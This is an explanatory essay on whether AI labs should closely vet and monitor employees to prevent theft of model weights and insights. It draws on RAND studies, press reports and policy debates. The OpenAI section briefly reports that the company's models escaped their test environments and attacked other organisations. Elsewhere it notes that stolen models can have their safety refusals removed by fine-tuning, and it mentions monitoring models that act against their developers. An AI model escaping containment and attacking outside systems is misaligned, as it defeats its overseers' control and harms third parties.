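# Insider Threats and the Theft of Frontier AI Model Weights: Is Close Surveillance of Lab Employees Justified?

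## What model weights are, who might steal them, and what makes monitoring proportionate

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. A handful of companies build these models, and most keep their best ones closed, meaning that customers send requests to the company's servers and receive answers but don't receive a copy of the model. The company keeps the file of model weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone with this file and enough computing power can run the model.

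Much of the worry about theft concerns staff at AI companies, because they work with the weights every day. They could steal the weights themselves, or an outside thief could get in through them. Some security specialists want the companies to vet employees strictly and monitor their work closely. Critics reply that this harms innocent people and good research, and may catch few thieves. Others would focus on securing the weights, so that less depends on trusting or watching anyone.

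### What a thief gets, and what is still missing

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights file because it contains nearly everything expensive about a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a large language model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). At that rate, the price of GPT-4's training would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Those models are old now, but a copy is attractive because running a model costs so much less than making one.

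A thief who copies the weights also avoids most of the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards are software that checks customers' requests for signs of misuse, and these stay on the company's servers. Others are habits of refusal trained into the model. These are copied with the file, but a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, concluded in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that there is "almost nothing to stop an actor" from abusing a model after that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly judges that when developers publish weights on purpose, the safeguards are fairly easy to remove and nobody can recall the file. The same applies to a stolen file once it has begun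 to circulate.

The thief still needs computing power. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a single AI chip, so a thief would have to own or rent a group of chips working together. The thief also needs the architecture, the design that the numbers fit into. A short table outlines Kimi K3's architecture, including its 93 layers, 96 attention heads and 896 sub-networks, 16 of which handle any one token. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, though Nevo cautioned that this does not always work completely. Someone also has to know enough machine learning to run the model. Nevo called all this "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. That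 seems right for a state or a rival laboratory, but a lone criminal might find the weights easier to sell than to use.

### Ideas that fit in a sentence

Besides model weights, companies have algorithmic insights worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study, defines these as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Past examples include the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make later answers better. Other insights only make a finished model cheaper to run. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, progress in algorithms generally halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

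Weights and insights differ most in where they are kept. A company can keep a weight file on a few servers and let most staff use the model without being able to read the file. The file's size also makes copying slower and easier to notice. An insight is spread over code, documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Participants in the 2026 study thought that an idea as important as the transformer's could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Some of the most important insights are also among the shortest, so a more valuable insight is not necessarily harder to steal.

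Stolen weights give the thief a capability that works immediately, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The two overlap a little, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

A company can lock down a file of weights but not a researcher's memory, so it has to protect insights by limiting who knows them, and then by trusting, vetting or watching the people who do. Limiting access to what each person's job requires is called compartmentalisation. A good argument for monitoring people who carry insights may therefore be a poor one for monitoring people who merely use weights. Some copying doesn't require an insider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines distillation in its glossary as a method in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs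 of a stronger "teacher".

### Kinds of insider

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who have left. CISA distinguishes negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them, from those who make accidental mistakes, such as mistyping an email address. Malicious insiders act for gain or out of a grievance. Recruited insiders, whom CISA calls collusive, work with someone outside the organisation. In September 2026, CISA added material on AI and remote work to its separate guide for organisations that run insider-threat programmes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

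Coerced insiders fit this scheme poorly because they act neither for benefit nor from resentment. RAND lists extortion and bribery among the ways to reach weights through people, along with "candidate placement", in which an outsider gets their own person hired. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists financial pressure, foreign recruitment and ideology as ways an insider might be compromised.

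No single measure works for all these people. A background check may expose a planted applicant's invented history, but it won't identify an honest engineer who is blackmailed three years later. Training helps careless employees avoid mistakes, but it does little to prevent deliberate theft.

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example in which a company lets 50 people read the weights in full and is 98% confident that each one won't leak them. If the 50 act independently, the chance that nobody leaks the file is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves a chance of almost two in three that somebody does. The 98% is an illustration that nobody has measured, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 99.9% confidence, the chance of a leak falls to about 5%. Vetting and monitoring are attempts to raise that confidence, but a company could instead leave it at 98% and restrict access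 to five people, which lowers the chance of a leak to about 10%.

### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

Insiders can be recruited or coerced by a criminal group after money, a competitor that wants to save years of work, or a state. RAND sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" based on their resources, not their motives.

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
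|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Routine operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
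| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Two scales of defence correspond to this scale of attackers. Security levels SL1 to SL5 describe the protection of weights, and each level is meant to stop the attacker with the same number. The claims are weaker at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added matching insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. A company may choose different levels for each, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. The scales describe what it would probably take to stop a given attacker, but both teams left open whether a company should go that far.

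RAND places insiders at OC3, alongside criminal syndicates. An employee has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but starts with access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND put them together because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A company at SL3 has a reasonable defence against a disgruntled engineer but much less against one who works for an intelligence service. Each attacker level includes the abilities of the levels below it, so a state at OC4 can bribe or plant an employee and then support that person with its own hackers and equipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take up planted operatives only at ISL4, and write that detecting them remains difficult even there.

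These levels rest on expert opinion. For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. They helped score 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 for how feasible each would be for each level of attacker, against a hypothetical technology company with only basic defences. Most commented on a minority of the methods, and the published scores are rough averages. Their views on attacks through people varied widely, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The 2026 study drew on 20 experts, ten at a meeting in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. Their top concern was human intelligence, meaning attempts to get secrets through people, and they judged that even amateurs could feasibly exploit risks from former employees.

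The scores concern whether an attack could succeed, and neither study estimates how often staff at AI companies steal or leak. A count of known cases would be biased, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Four practices that people call surveillance

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, finances and foreign ties, before or during employment. Its strictness varies. *AI Security Priorities* describes the options of extending the government's security clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or borrowing parts of it, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance.

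Logs of access to a sensitive asset, such as a weight file, record who opened it, when, from which machine, and how much they copied. An employee who never accesses the weights does not appear in the logs.

Close monitoring is the continuous collection and review of what individual employees do on their devices, in messages and in buildings. How intrusive it is can vary. Woods, a professor of internet law, notes that European judges distinguish between monitoring the flow of communications and monitoring their content (2017). An employer who knows that an engineer wrote to a competitor's recruiter has intruded less than one who has read the message.

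In machine surveillance, software does the reviewing. It may search staff records for particular words or give each employee a risk score, and it may itself be an AI model. One form listed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, user and entity behaviour analytics, learns what is normal for each person or device and flags departures from it. Companies could once read only as much as their human reviewers had time for, but software largely removes that limit.

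The categories overlap in practice. When a company feeds its access logs into a system that also scores messages and door-badge records, the logs become part of machine surveillance. The distinctions are still useful, because when two people disagree about "surveillance," one may be defending access logs while the other is attacking the reading of private messages.

### Four questions about proportionality

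Privacy regulators and courts have long had to weigh employee monitoring, and their tests are similar. The law firm Emond Harnden sets out the Canadian Privacy Commissioner's test as four questions about need, effectiveness, proportionality and less invasive alternatives. The Commissioner's office includes the same elements in *Privacy in the Workplace*. In Bărbulescu v. Romania, an employer had dismissed a man after reading his messages. According to the Council of Europe's *Monitoring an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach*, the European Court of Human Rights faulted the Romanian courts for not establishing what specific reasons justified the monitoring or whether something less intrusive was available.

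For an AI company, the questions are whether the threat is real and grave, whether the measure reduces it, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the gains exceed the harms. The questions apply to each measure separately, so access logs might pass even if reading employees' messages does not.

The seriousness of a theft and its likelihood should be assessed separately, because a theft could be very serious and still be rare. RAND's studies address how feasible theft is more than how often it happens. A measure's effectiveness depends on how much theft it prevents beyond what existing controls would have stopped, which may differ between a careless employee and one recruited to steal.

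A less intrusive option can be narrower monitoring as well as a different method. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes an employer who put a camera in a truck to improve safety. The camera recorded sound and pictures continuously, and could keep recording when the driver was off duty. The Commissioner found the loss of privacy out of proportion to the benefit, because the company could have recorded only while the driver was working or driving. For model weights, the obvious alternative to watching people is to secure the files better, but there are fewer such alternatives for protecting insights.

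Whether monitoring is proportionate is the hardest of these questions to put in figures. In a survey commissioned by the UK's data protection regulator, ICO (2023), 70% of people said they would find monitoring at work intrusive, and only 19% said they would feel comfortable taking a new job if they knew the employer would monitor them. The survey covered the public, and AI researchers may feel differently. But monitoring harms everyone it covers, while its benefit comes from preventing a rare theft, so whether it is proportionate depends a good deal on how many people the company watches. Monitoring thirty engineers who can read the weights is easier to justify than monitoring a whole staff of three thousand.

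## How leading AI companies vet and watch their staff

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an AI company watches thirty people or three thousand. The companies make short statements to reporters, and publicly traded ones also file documents with regulators and can be held liable for false statements in them. Most of the detail comes from current and former employees who speak to journalists anonymously, mostly about OpenAI.

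### OpenAI

OpenAI began strengthening its security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The article summarizes a Financial Times report that relied on several people close to the company, who described stricter controls on sensitive information and "enhanced vetting" of staff. That phrase could mean anything from an extra reference call to an investigation of an applicant's foreign ties.

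SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that while OpenAI was developing its 2024 model o1, it kept the project's code, data and even conversations about it from other teams. The company also introduced fingerprint scans at sensitive labs, blocked internal systems from the internet by default, and kept some infrastructure off outside networks altogether. Some staff found the rules nearly unworkable. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* repeated one unnamed person's complaint that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI later refined its approach. These measures mostly restrict staff rather than monitor them, although a fingerprint reader also records who entered a room and when.

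In November 2026, the Financial Times returned to the subject in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Citing a person familiar with the company's plans, it reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Other appointments are on the record. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became global head of corporate security in August 2025, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency, sits on the board. OpenAI told the newspaper only that it takes the protection of its technology, data and people seriously. The hires suggest that OpenAI considers foreign intelligence services a serious threat, but they don't show what the new staff do day to day.

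The most intrusive practice attributed to OpenAI is also the least well sourced. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers* relays a report by the technology news site The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter. When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search company documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The model looks for files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

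If the report is right, this is a limited kind of machine surveillance. The search starts from a known leak and works backwards, so it need not give every employee a running risk score, but it does require a system that can read everyone's messages. It produces a list of people who could have leaked the information and doesn't identify the person who did. The list is useful if four people could open the document but nearly worthless if a thousand could, because at least 999 of them would be innocent.

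Many people at OpenAI apparently had broad internal access for years. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter. It was published in November, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. The five said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including with senior leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

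AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), the fullest version of the story, reports that employees were worried because OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own job. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and on Slack. The repository's density may have deterred some would-be thieves, but an AI agent can now search that much material.

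OpenAI disputed the extent of the problem. It told the agency that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository contains neither the model weights nor other critical details of its models. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, said OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job". Two people said the company had begun to change its strategy under Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive. One of them said Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026.

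There is decent evidence that access was too broad, since five sources agree and the company disputes the extent of the problem more than its existence, but the evidence about conditions now is weaker. The account also seems to conflict with the 2025 reports of extreme compartmentalisation, but they could both be true if OpenAI restricted access to a few flagship projects and left most of its code open to its engineers. According to OpenAI's description, the exposed material was mainly algorithmic insights. The employees wanted tighter limits on what each person could see, which is quite different from closer surveillance.

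Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, gave a reason for the slow response in a post on X, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes similar pressure in a separate episode. Two employees emailed executives to warn them about security, and were told that tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. This failure to contain AI models isn't evidence about theft by staff.

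### Anthropic

Anthropic has been more direct about monitoring. It told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The newspaper also reported, citing a person familiar with the company's plans, that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which Constantin describes as jobs watching Anthropic's own staff. In 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include Roy Blunt, a former senator, and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, though the council may have no part in monitoring employees.

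Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26, before selling shares to the public, and then amended it. In the amended filing, Anthropic warns investors that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. It also warns that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

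Companies write risk warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a statement that something *could* happen is weak evidence. The line about false identities is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened. But it does not show how many people tried, whether any of them were hired, or what they wanted. Someone who applies under an invented name may want a salary rather than secrets.

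### The insiders whom Anthropic's policy left out

Anthropic also addresses insiders in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from AI. In May 2025, the policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models whose abilities passed certain thresholds. These safeguards included a security standard under which the company should be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the weights, and the policy listed the attackers this standard did not cover.

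On May 14, 2025, in a revision it called minor, Anthropic expanded the list of threats its security standard does not cover. Until then, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. The new version, 2.2, excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders separately, so either condition was enough. The standard therefore no longer covered a skilled engineer with access to the weights who wanted to sell them without any state involvement, or a less skilled employee whom a foreign government had recruited.

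The policy's footnote defined a "sophisticated" insider by access, regardless of skill. The term meant anyone who had persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who could request access for a limited time. The standard covered protection against "basic" insiders, the employees without such access, but not against sophisticated ones, who were best placed to take the weights.

This started an argument online about whether Anthropic was meeting its own standard, and much of it was about who counts as an insider. Anthropic's models run partly in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One critic read "insiders" as Anthropic's own employees, which would make the cloud companies' executives and data-centre managers outsiders, and Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against them. The critic thought some of them could probably get the weights if senior colleagues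 helped them avoid supervision, and concluded that Anthropic was breaching its policy.

Someone at Anthropic replied that the term was never limited to its own employees. The critic answered that such a definition might take in 2,000 to 3,000 people, and that most readers would have guessed 50 to 100. If each person has a 99.9% chance of not leaking the weights, and they act independently, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 100 people and about 86% with 2,000. The 99.9% figure is as arbitrary as Nevo's 98%. The person at Anthropic doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and then explained that "sophisticated insider" was meant to cover people with authorised access to the weights themselves, a narrower group than the footnote's wording suggests.

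The narrower definition resolves the complaint about numbers but revives the charge of a breach, because the standard again covers cloud staff who can reach the machines but lack authorised access. Defenders of Anthropic argued that such people would find theft very difficult. Amazon's cloud hardware, for example, gives Amazon's staff no route to customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. The critic doubted that current hardware would stop a skilled team with unlimited physical access. The person at Anthropic believed the company was meeting the standard but did not claim to know every detail of its partners' controls. The two sides did not settle the matter, and nobody can settle it without access to those controls.

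The critic seems to have the better case on the wording, since the footnote referred to access to systems and its defender had to explain that it meant something else. It is much less clear whether Anthropic was in breach. The person at Anthropic also pointed out that leaving an attacker out of the standard doesn't mean ignoring a theft if it happens, and that the main worry about models at that level was misuse by individuals or small terrorist groups. A company can reasonably decide that it cannot yet promise to stop a spy with legitimate access. RAND's scale implies much the same, since only its top two levels cover defence against serious state operations.

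Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, as current. The main parts of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now cover recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and governance, while an appendix holds notes on the ASLs. The 2025 footnote is good evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to promise then, but not of its present commitments.

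### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Meta's Superintelligence Lab reportedly occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times report. This form of compartmentalisation has the merit of not granting access by rank. It does not show how closely Meta watches the people who work inside.

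None of this is evidence of how Google DeepMind or xAI vets and monitors its staff. The companies differ in size, age and ownership, and an AI lab inside a large corporation may inherit most of its vetting and monitoring from the parent company. Even the three companies described here differ too much in their reported measures for one to be a good guide to another.

### Recording staff for other reasons

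A company may record its employees' work for reasons unrelated to theft, such as measuring productivity or collecting examples of people using software so that a model can learn to do the same tasks. One program could serve all these purposes, so they are easy to confuse. If a company tracks keystrokes to gather training data, that isn't evidence that it is guarding against spies, and the tracking needs its own justification. Training data can come from volunteers, with names removed, but security monitoring has to identify employees and can't be voluntary, because a spy could decline. The practices reported at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are security measures, and the reports don't show that the companies also use them to judge how hard employees work.

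Some monitoring targets AI models. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the company monitors internal use of its models as part of its defence against models that act against their developers' intentions. But when an engineer works with a model all day, a record of what the model did is also a fairly complete record of what the engineer did. A company could collect such records to catch a misbehaving model and later search them for a leaker, and its staff might not notice the change.

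OpenAI's reported search tool raises a similar difficulty. An employee who tells a journalist about a quarrel between executives has leaked information, but not the means to build or run a model. A company may have good reasons to look for both kinds of leaker, but success at finding employees who talk to journalists would be little evidence that it could catch a trained spy, who does not want the material published.

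### What outsiders cannot learn

Journalists hear more about visible security measures than about digital monitoring, because any of the hundreds of employees who walk through a turnstile every day can describe it, while only a few people know what the monitoring software records. The public may therefore overestimate how much these companies rely on physical security and underestimate how closely they monitor their networks.

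Outsiders cannot tell which data the companies collect or how long they keep it. "Insider-risk monitoring" could mean anything from access logs for the weight file to software that reads every message. If a company deletes its records after thirty days, they can help it catch a hasty thief but are unlikely to expose a patient one. Keeping them for ten years may catch the patient thief, but the company then also holds a decade of its employees' private remarks, which would be valuable to thieves too.

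The number of alerts and the share that prove correct are also unknown, and each figure means little without the other. Two thousand alerts a year might reflect a serious threat or a badly tuned program, and a year with none might mean that staff are honest or that the system misses everything. The share of correct alerts would also need careful definition, because a confirmed case could involve an employee who broke a file storage rule or one who was copying secrets for a government.

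Companies have a fair reason to keep some details of their monitoring private, since a list of exactly what they record would help a thief avoid detection. That reason is much weaker for retention periods, the number of people covered, or yearly totals of alerts and confirmed cases. If even the totals are too sensitive to publish, an outside reviewer could check them in confidence. Anthropic's current policy already includes procedures for external review of its risk reports and for redacting the public copies, and the same arrangement could cover staff monitoring.

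## The case for strict vetting and close monitoring

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, publicly argued in June 2024 for monitoring staff closely, about seven months before DeepSeek's release hurried OpenAI into stricter rules. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he complained that thousands of people across the AI companies had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He thought only dozens at each company needed the details of any one breakthrough, and proposed to "vet, silo, and intensively monitor these people". For the most advanced future systems, he wanted security clearances, regular integrity tests, and "constant monitoring and substantially reduced freedoms to leave".

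Others have since added numbers, congressional testimony and official backing to Aschenbrenner's argument. Many people who accept its early steps do not accept its conclusion.

### From national security to the individual employee

The case for strict vetting and close monitoring begins with the claim that frontier models matter to national security. Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to build the most powerful weapon America had ever made by the end of the decade. Senior officials now use similar language. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, calling victory in the superintelligence race "a national security prerogative",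 and Kash Patel, the FBI director, calling the protection of American work on it "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities".

If the models matter that much, other states will spend heavily to get them. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would commit billions of dollars and thousands of people once its leaders understood what was at stake. He estimated that better algorithms were making computing power go roughly three times as far each year, so stealing two years of secret progress would be worth about as much as having ten times as many chips. American export controls, by his estimate, had made computing power perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies. A government that restricts chips but doesn't protect algorithmic insights could therefore lose more through leaks than it gains from the controls.

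He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, testified to a House committee that the lead was about seven months (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). Stolen insights might partly explain why the lead is smaller than he expected. But Mahmood attributes the steady gap largely to distillation, and Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries, so the size of the gap is poor evidence of how much insiders have taken.

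Attackers can also get past technical defences by bribing or pressuring people inside a company, and bribes may be cheap. Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to obtain important insights from an American AI company at the time. Mahmood told Congress that a company's security depends on "the least trustworthy lab researcher" who knows its secrets. He added that Chinese spies put immense pressure on Chinese nationals doing research abroad, and that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to cooperate. The law is evidence that Beijing can make such demands, but not of how many researchers have received one or given in.

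Restricting the connections out of a data centre helps to protect the weights, but not the insights in employees' heads. Dean compared stealing about two terabytes of weights with stealing one kilobyte of insight, a longish paragraph that an employee could memorise. Dean put the difference at around a million times, though those two figures imply about two billion. By Dean's definition, a company has failed to protect its insights if an attacker obtains one of the ten most important kilobytes of the past month.

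Dean then estimated how many employees might be leaking, assuming that 0.5% of the staff with privileged access at the leading American company are compromised, as spies or through coercion, and that the share peaks at 1% in 2026. With about 2,000 such employees, the peak would mean about 20 leakers. Reducing access to 200 people would help a great deal, but at the same rates the chance that at least one of them is compromised would still be between 63% and 87%, if each person's behaviour is independent of the others'. Advocates of monitoring conclude that a company has to watch the people who still have access.

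The 0.5% comes from the number of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. This is a single wartime case, and it supports the argument less well than it first appears to, because those employees already worked under military security, and Los Alamos even censored their mail. The figure therefore partly measures how many spies get past close surveillance.

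Finally, nobody can undo a successful theft. Aschenbrenner worried most about a rival stealing a model that could do AI research by itself, just as such models were starting to speed up progress. The United States might then lose a lead of one or two years, which its developers could have used to make their systems safe. Because a single theft is enough to do this damage, advocates accept precautions that would be excessive for ordinary trade secrets. The argument is stronger for secrets that stay valuable longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks before someone else finds them or something better replaces them, while others may stay valuable for years.

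Aschenbrenner concludes that AI staff should accept the conditions that people in nuclear and intelligence work already live under. Few of the others go that far. Dean only forecasts that companies will isolate their staff from one another and eventually rely on "superhuman AI surveillance". Mahmood asked Congress for minimum security standards, legal protection for whistleblowers, and voluntary exercises in which the National Security Agency would test the companies' defences, including those against compromised insiders. After the OpenAI arrest, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, quoted researchers who wanted tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information, which could leave less to monitor.

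Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the surveillance in more detail than its advocates do. At ISL4, a company would combine records of building entries, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content and metadata of messages, and a security team would review departures from the normal pattern. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether these measures were worth the costs, though most accepted both that the costs were high and that the threat was real.

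### The comparison with security clearances

About four million people hold US security clearances, according to Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent who discussed insider threats with the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris in *Control & Computer Security*. Before granting one, investigators may look into an applicant's life back to the age of 18 and knock on neighbours' doors. Foreign travel makes this take longer. Vetting continues after hiring, and separate insider-threat teams look for unusual behaviour on the assumption that a spy may already be inside. Kelly couldn't take a phone into the office, and he went in every day of the COVID pandemic because he couldn't do the work at home.

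ISL5, the highest level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, would go further to protect the most valuable insights. Only people cleared by a single country could see them, travel would require approval, and some staff might have to live on site.

Aschenbrenner offers the early history of nuclear physics as evidence that scientists can accept such a change. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. German physicists had made a faulty measurement of graphite, had no published result to check it against, and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed their project. The episode is a good example of the value of secrecy, but it is weak evidence for surveillance because Fermi's colleagues persuaded him to keep quiet.

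People who apply for clearances also get some protections in return. A 1995 executive order entitled anyone refused a clearance to a written explanation as detailed as security allowed, the chance to see documents and reply, a lawyer at their own expense, and an appeal to a panel whose members came mostly from outside the security field. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely question the reasons for a refusal. But the government publishes its criteria for granting clearances, and the agency applying them answers to elected officials.

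The investigators also work under rules. Kelly explained that the FBI would not normally pick an employee at random and tempt them to sell secrets, because such a sting requires reasonable suspicion. Kelly also recommended keeping the insider-threat team somewhat independent of the security department, for the same reason companies keep their auditors separate.

An AI company that copied only the duties would offer its staff a much worse bargain. An engineer could lose access, and in practice a career in frontier AI, because of a risk score that nobody will explain. Advocates can fairly reply that a company doesn't need a statute to publish its criteria, explain its decisions or let someone outside the security team hear appeals. The government also reserves its strictest requirements for its most sensitive information. The full comparison therefore supports closely monitoring a small group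 under published rules, but not reading the messages of everyone at the company.

### Deterring thieves and protecting staff

Monitoring might also deter theft. An employee tempted to sell a secret has to weigh the reward against the penalty and the chance of getting caught, and an employer can raise that chance. Several measures in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make leaks traceable. For instance, a company can mark each person's copy of a document, or vary small details between copies and see which version leaks.

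This can deter employees only if they know that the company can trace leaks, so an entirely secret programme would lose much of the benefit. Deterrence should work best on someone who is tempted by money and has a career to lose. It should work less well on a spy who plans to leave the country, and perhaps hardly at all on someone whose family is under threat.

Advocates can argue that strict controls help coerced employees more than most. An intelligence officer has little reason to threaten an engineer who can't copy anything alone or unseen. At ISL4, at least two people must act together to access the most sensitive insights. Staff must also disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion, which gives the company a chance to help them before they have done anything wrong.

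Kelly noted that loyal employees can change after they run into debt, have trouble in a relationship or become disillusioned with their employer. A security team that notices such trouble early could offer support. But employees will disclose a debt or a blackmail threat only if they expect help rather than dismissal. If they hide it, a blackmailer can also threaten to reveal that they did.

Records can also protect people from false suspicion. If a document leaks and the logs show that only six people opened it, everyone else is largely cleared. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors say that camera footage showed the engineer near the conference room on several dates, though he had no authority to attend meetings there. Without the footage, many more people might have come under suspicion. But an innocent person can also walk past a room several times. Cameras and access logs provide most of this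 protection without anyone reading private messages.

### Does a private company have the authority?

A company can't imprison an employee for revealing a secret, and it has no public mandate to investigate people's private lives. Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He lists intense vetting and the threat of prison among the things that require a government, and he proposes involving one. In workshop polls that Dean cites, security professionals largely agreed that companies would need government help to reach the highest security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at ISL4 and ISL5 may be impossible without that help. If the government gave security clearances to a small number of AI staff, the demands on them would have a legal basis, and they could receive the rights that go with a clearance.

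Companies can also do a good deal to protect their secrets by themselves. Aschenbrenner points to quantitative trading firms, where people told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out a firm's advantage. These firms still keep their secrets, and their employees accept the restrictions as part of a well-paid job. Existing criminal law helps too. Mahmood notes that in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, even though there was no special clearance system for AI.

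These replies justify some measures better than others. An employment contract is a reasonable basis for restricting access to the weights and logging what people do with them, but a poor one for "reduced freedoms to leave", especially in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and the law voids most noncompete agreements. Companies would need new legislation to impose the most drastic duties, and lawmakers could attach safeguards to those duties.

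### Who gains from alarm?

Some people who warn about spies stand to benefit from the warnings. Security vendors sell more monitoring software when their customers are frightened. AI companies may attract investors and political support more easily if officials regard their models as strategic assets. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different worry, that treating AI as a contest between nations makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

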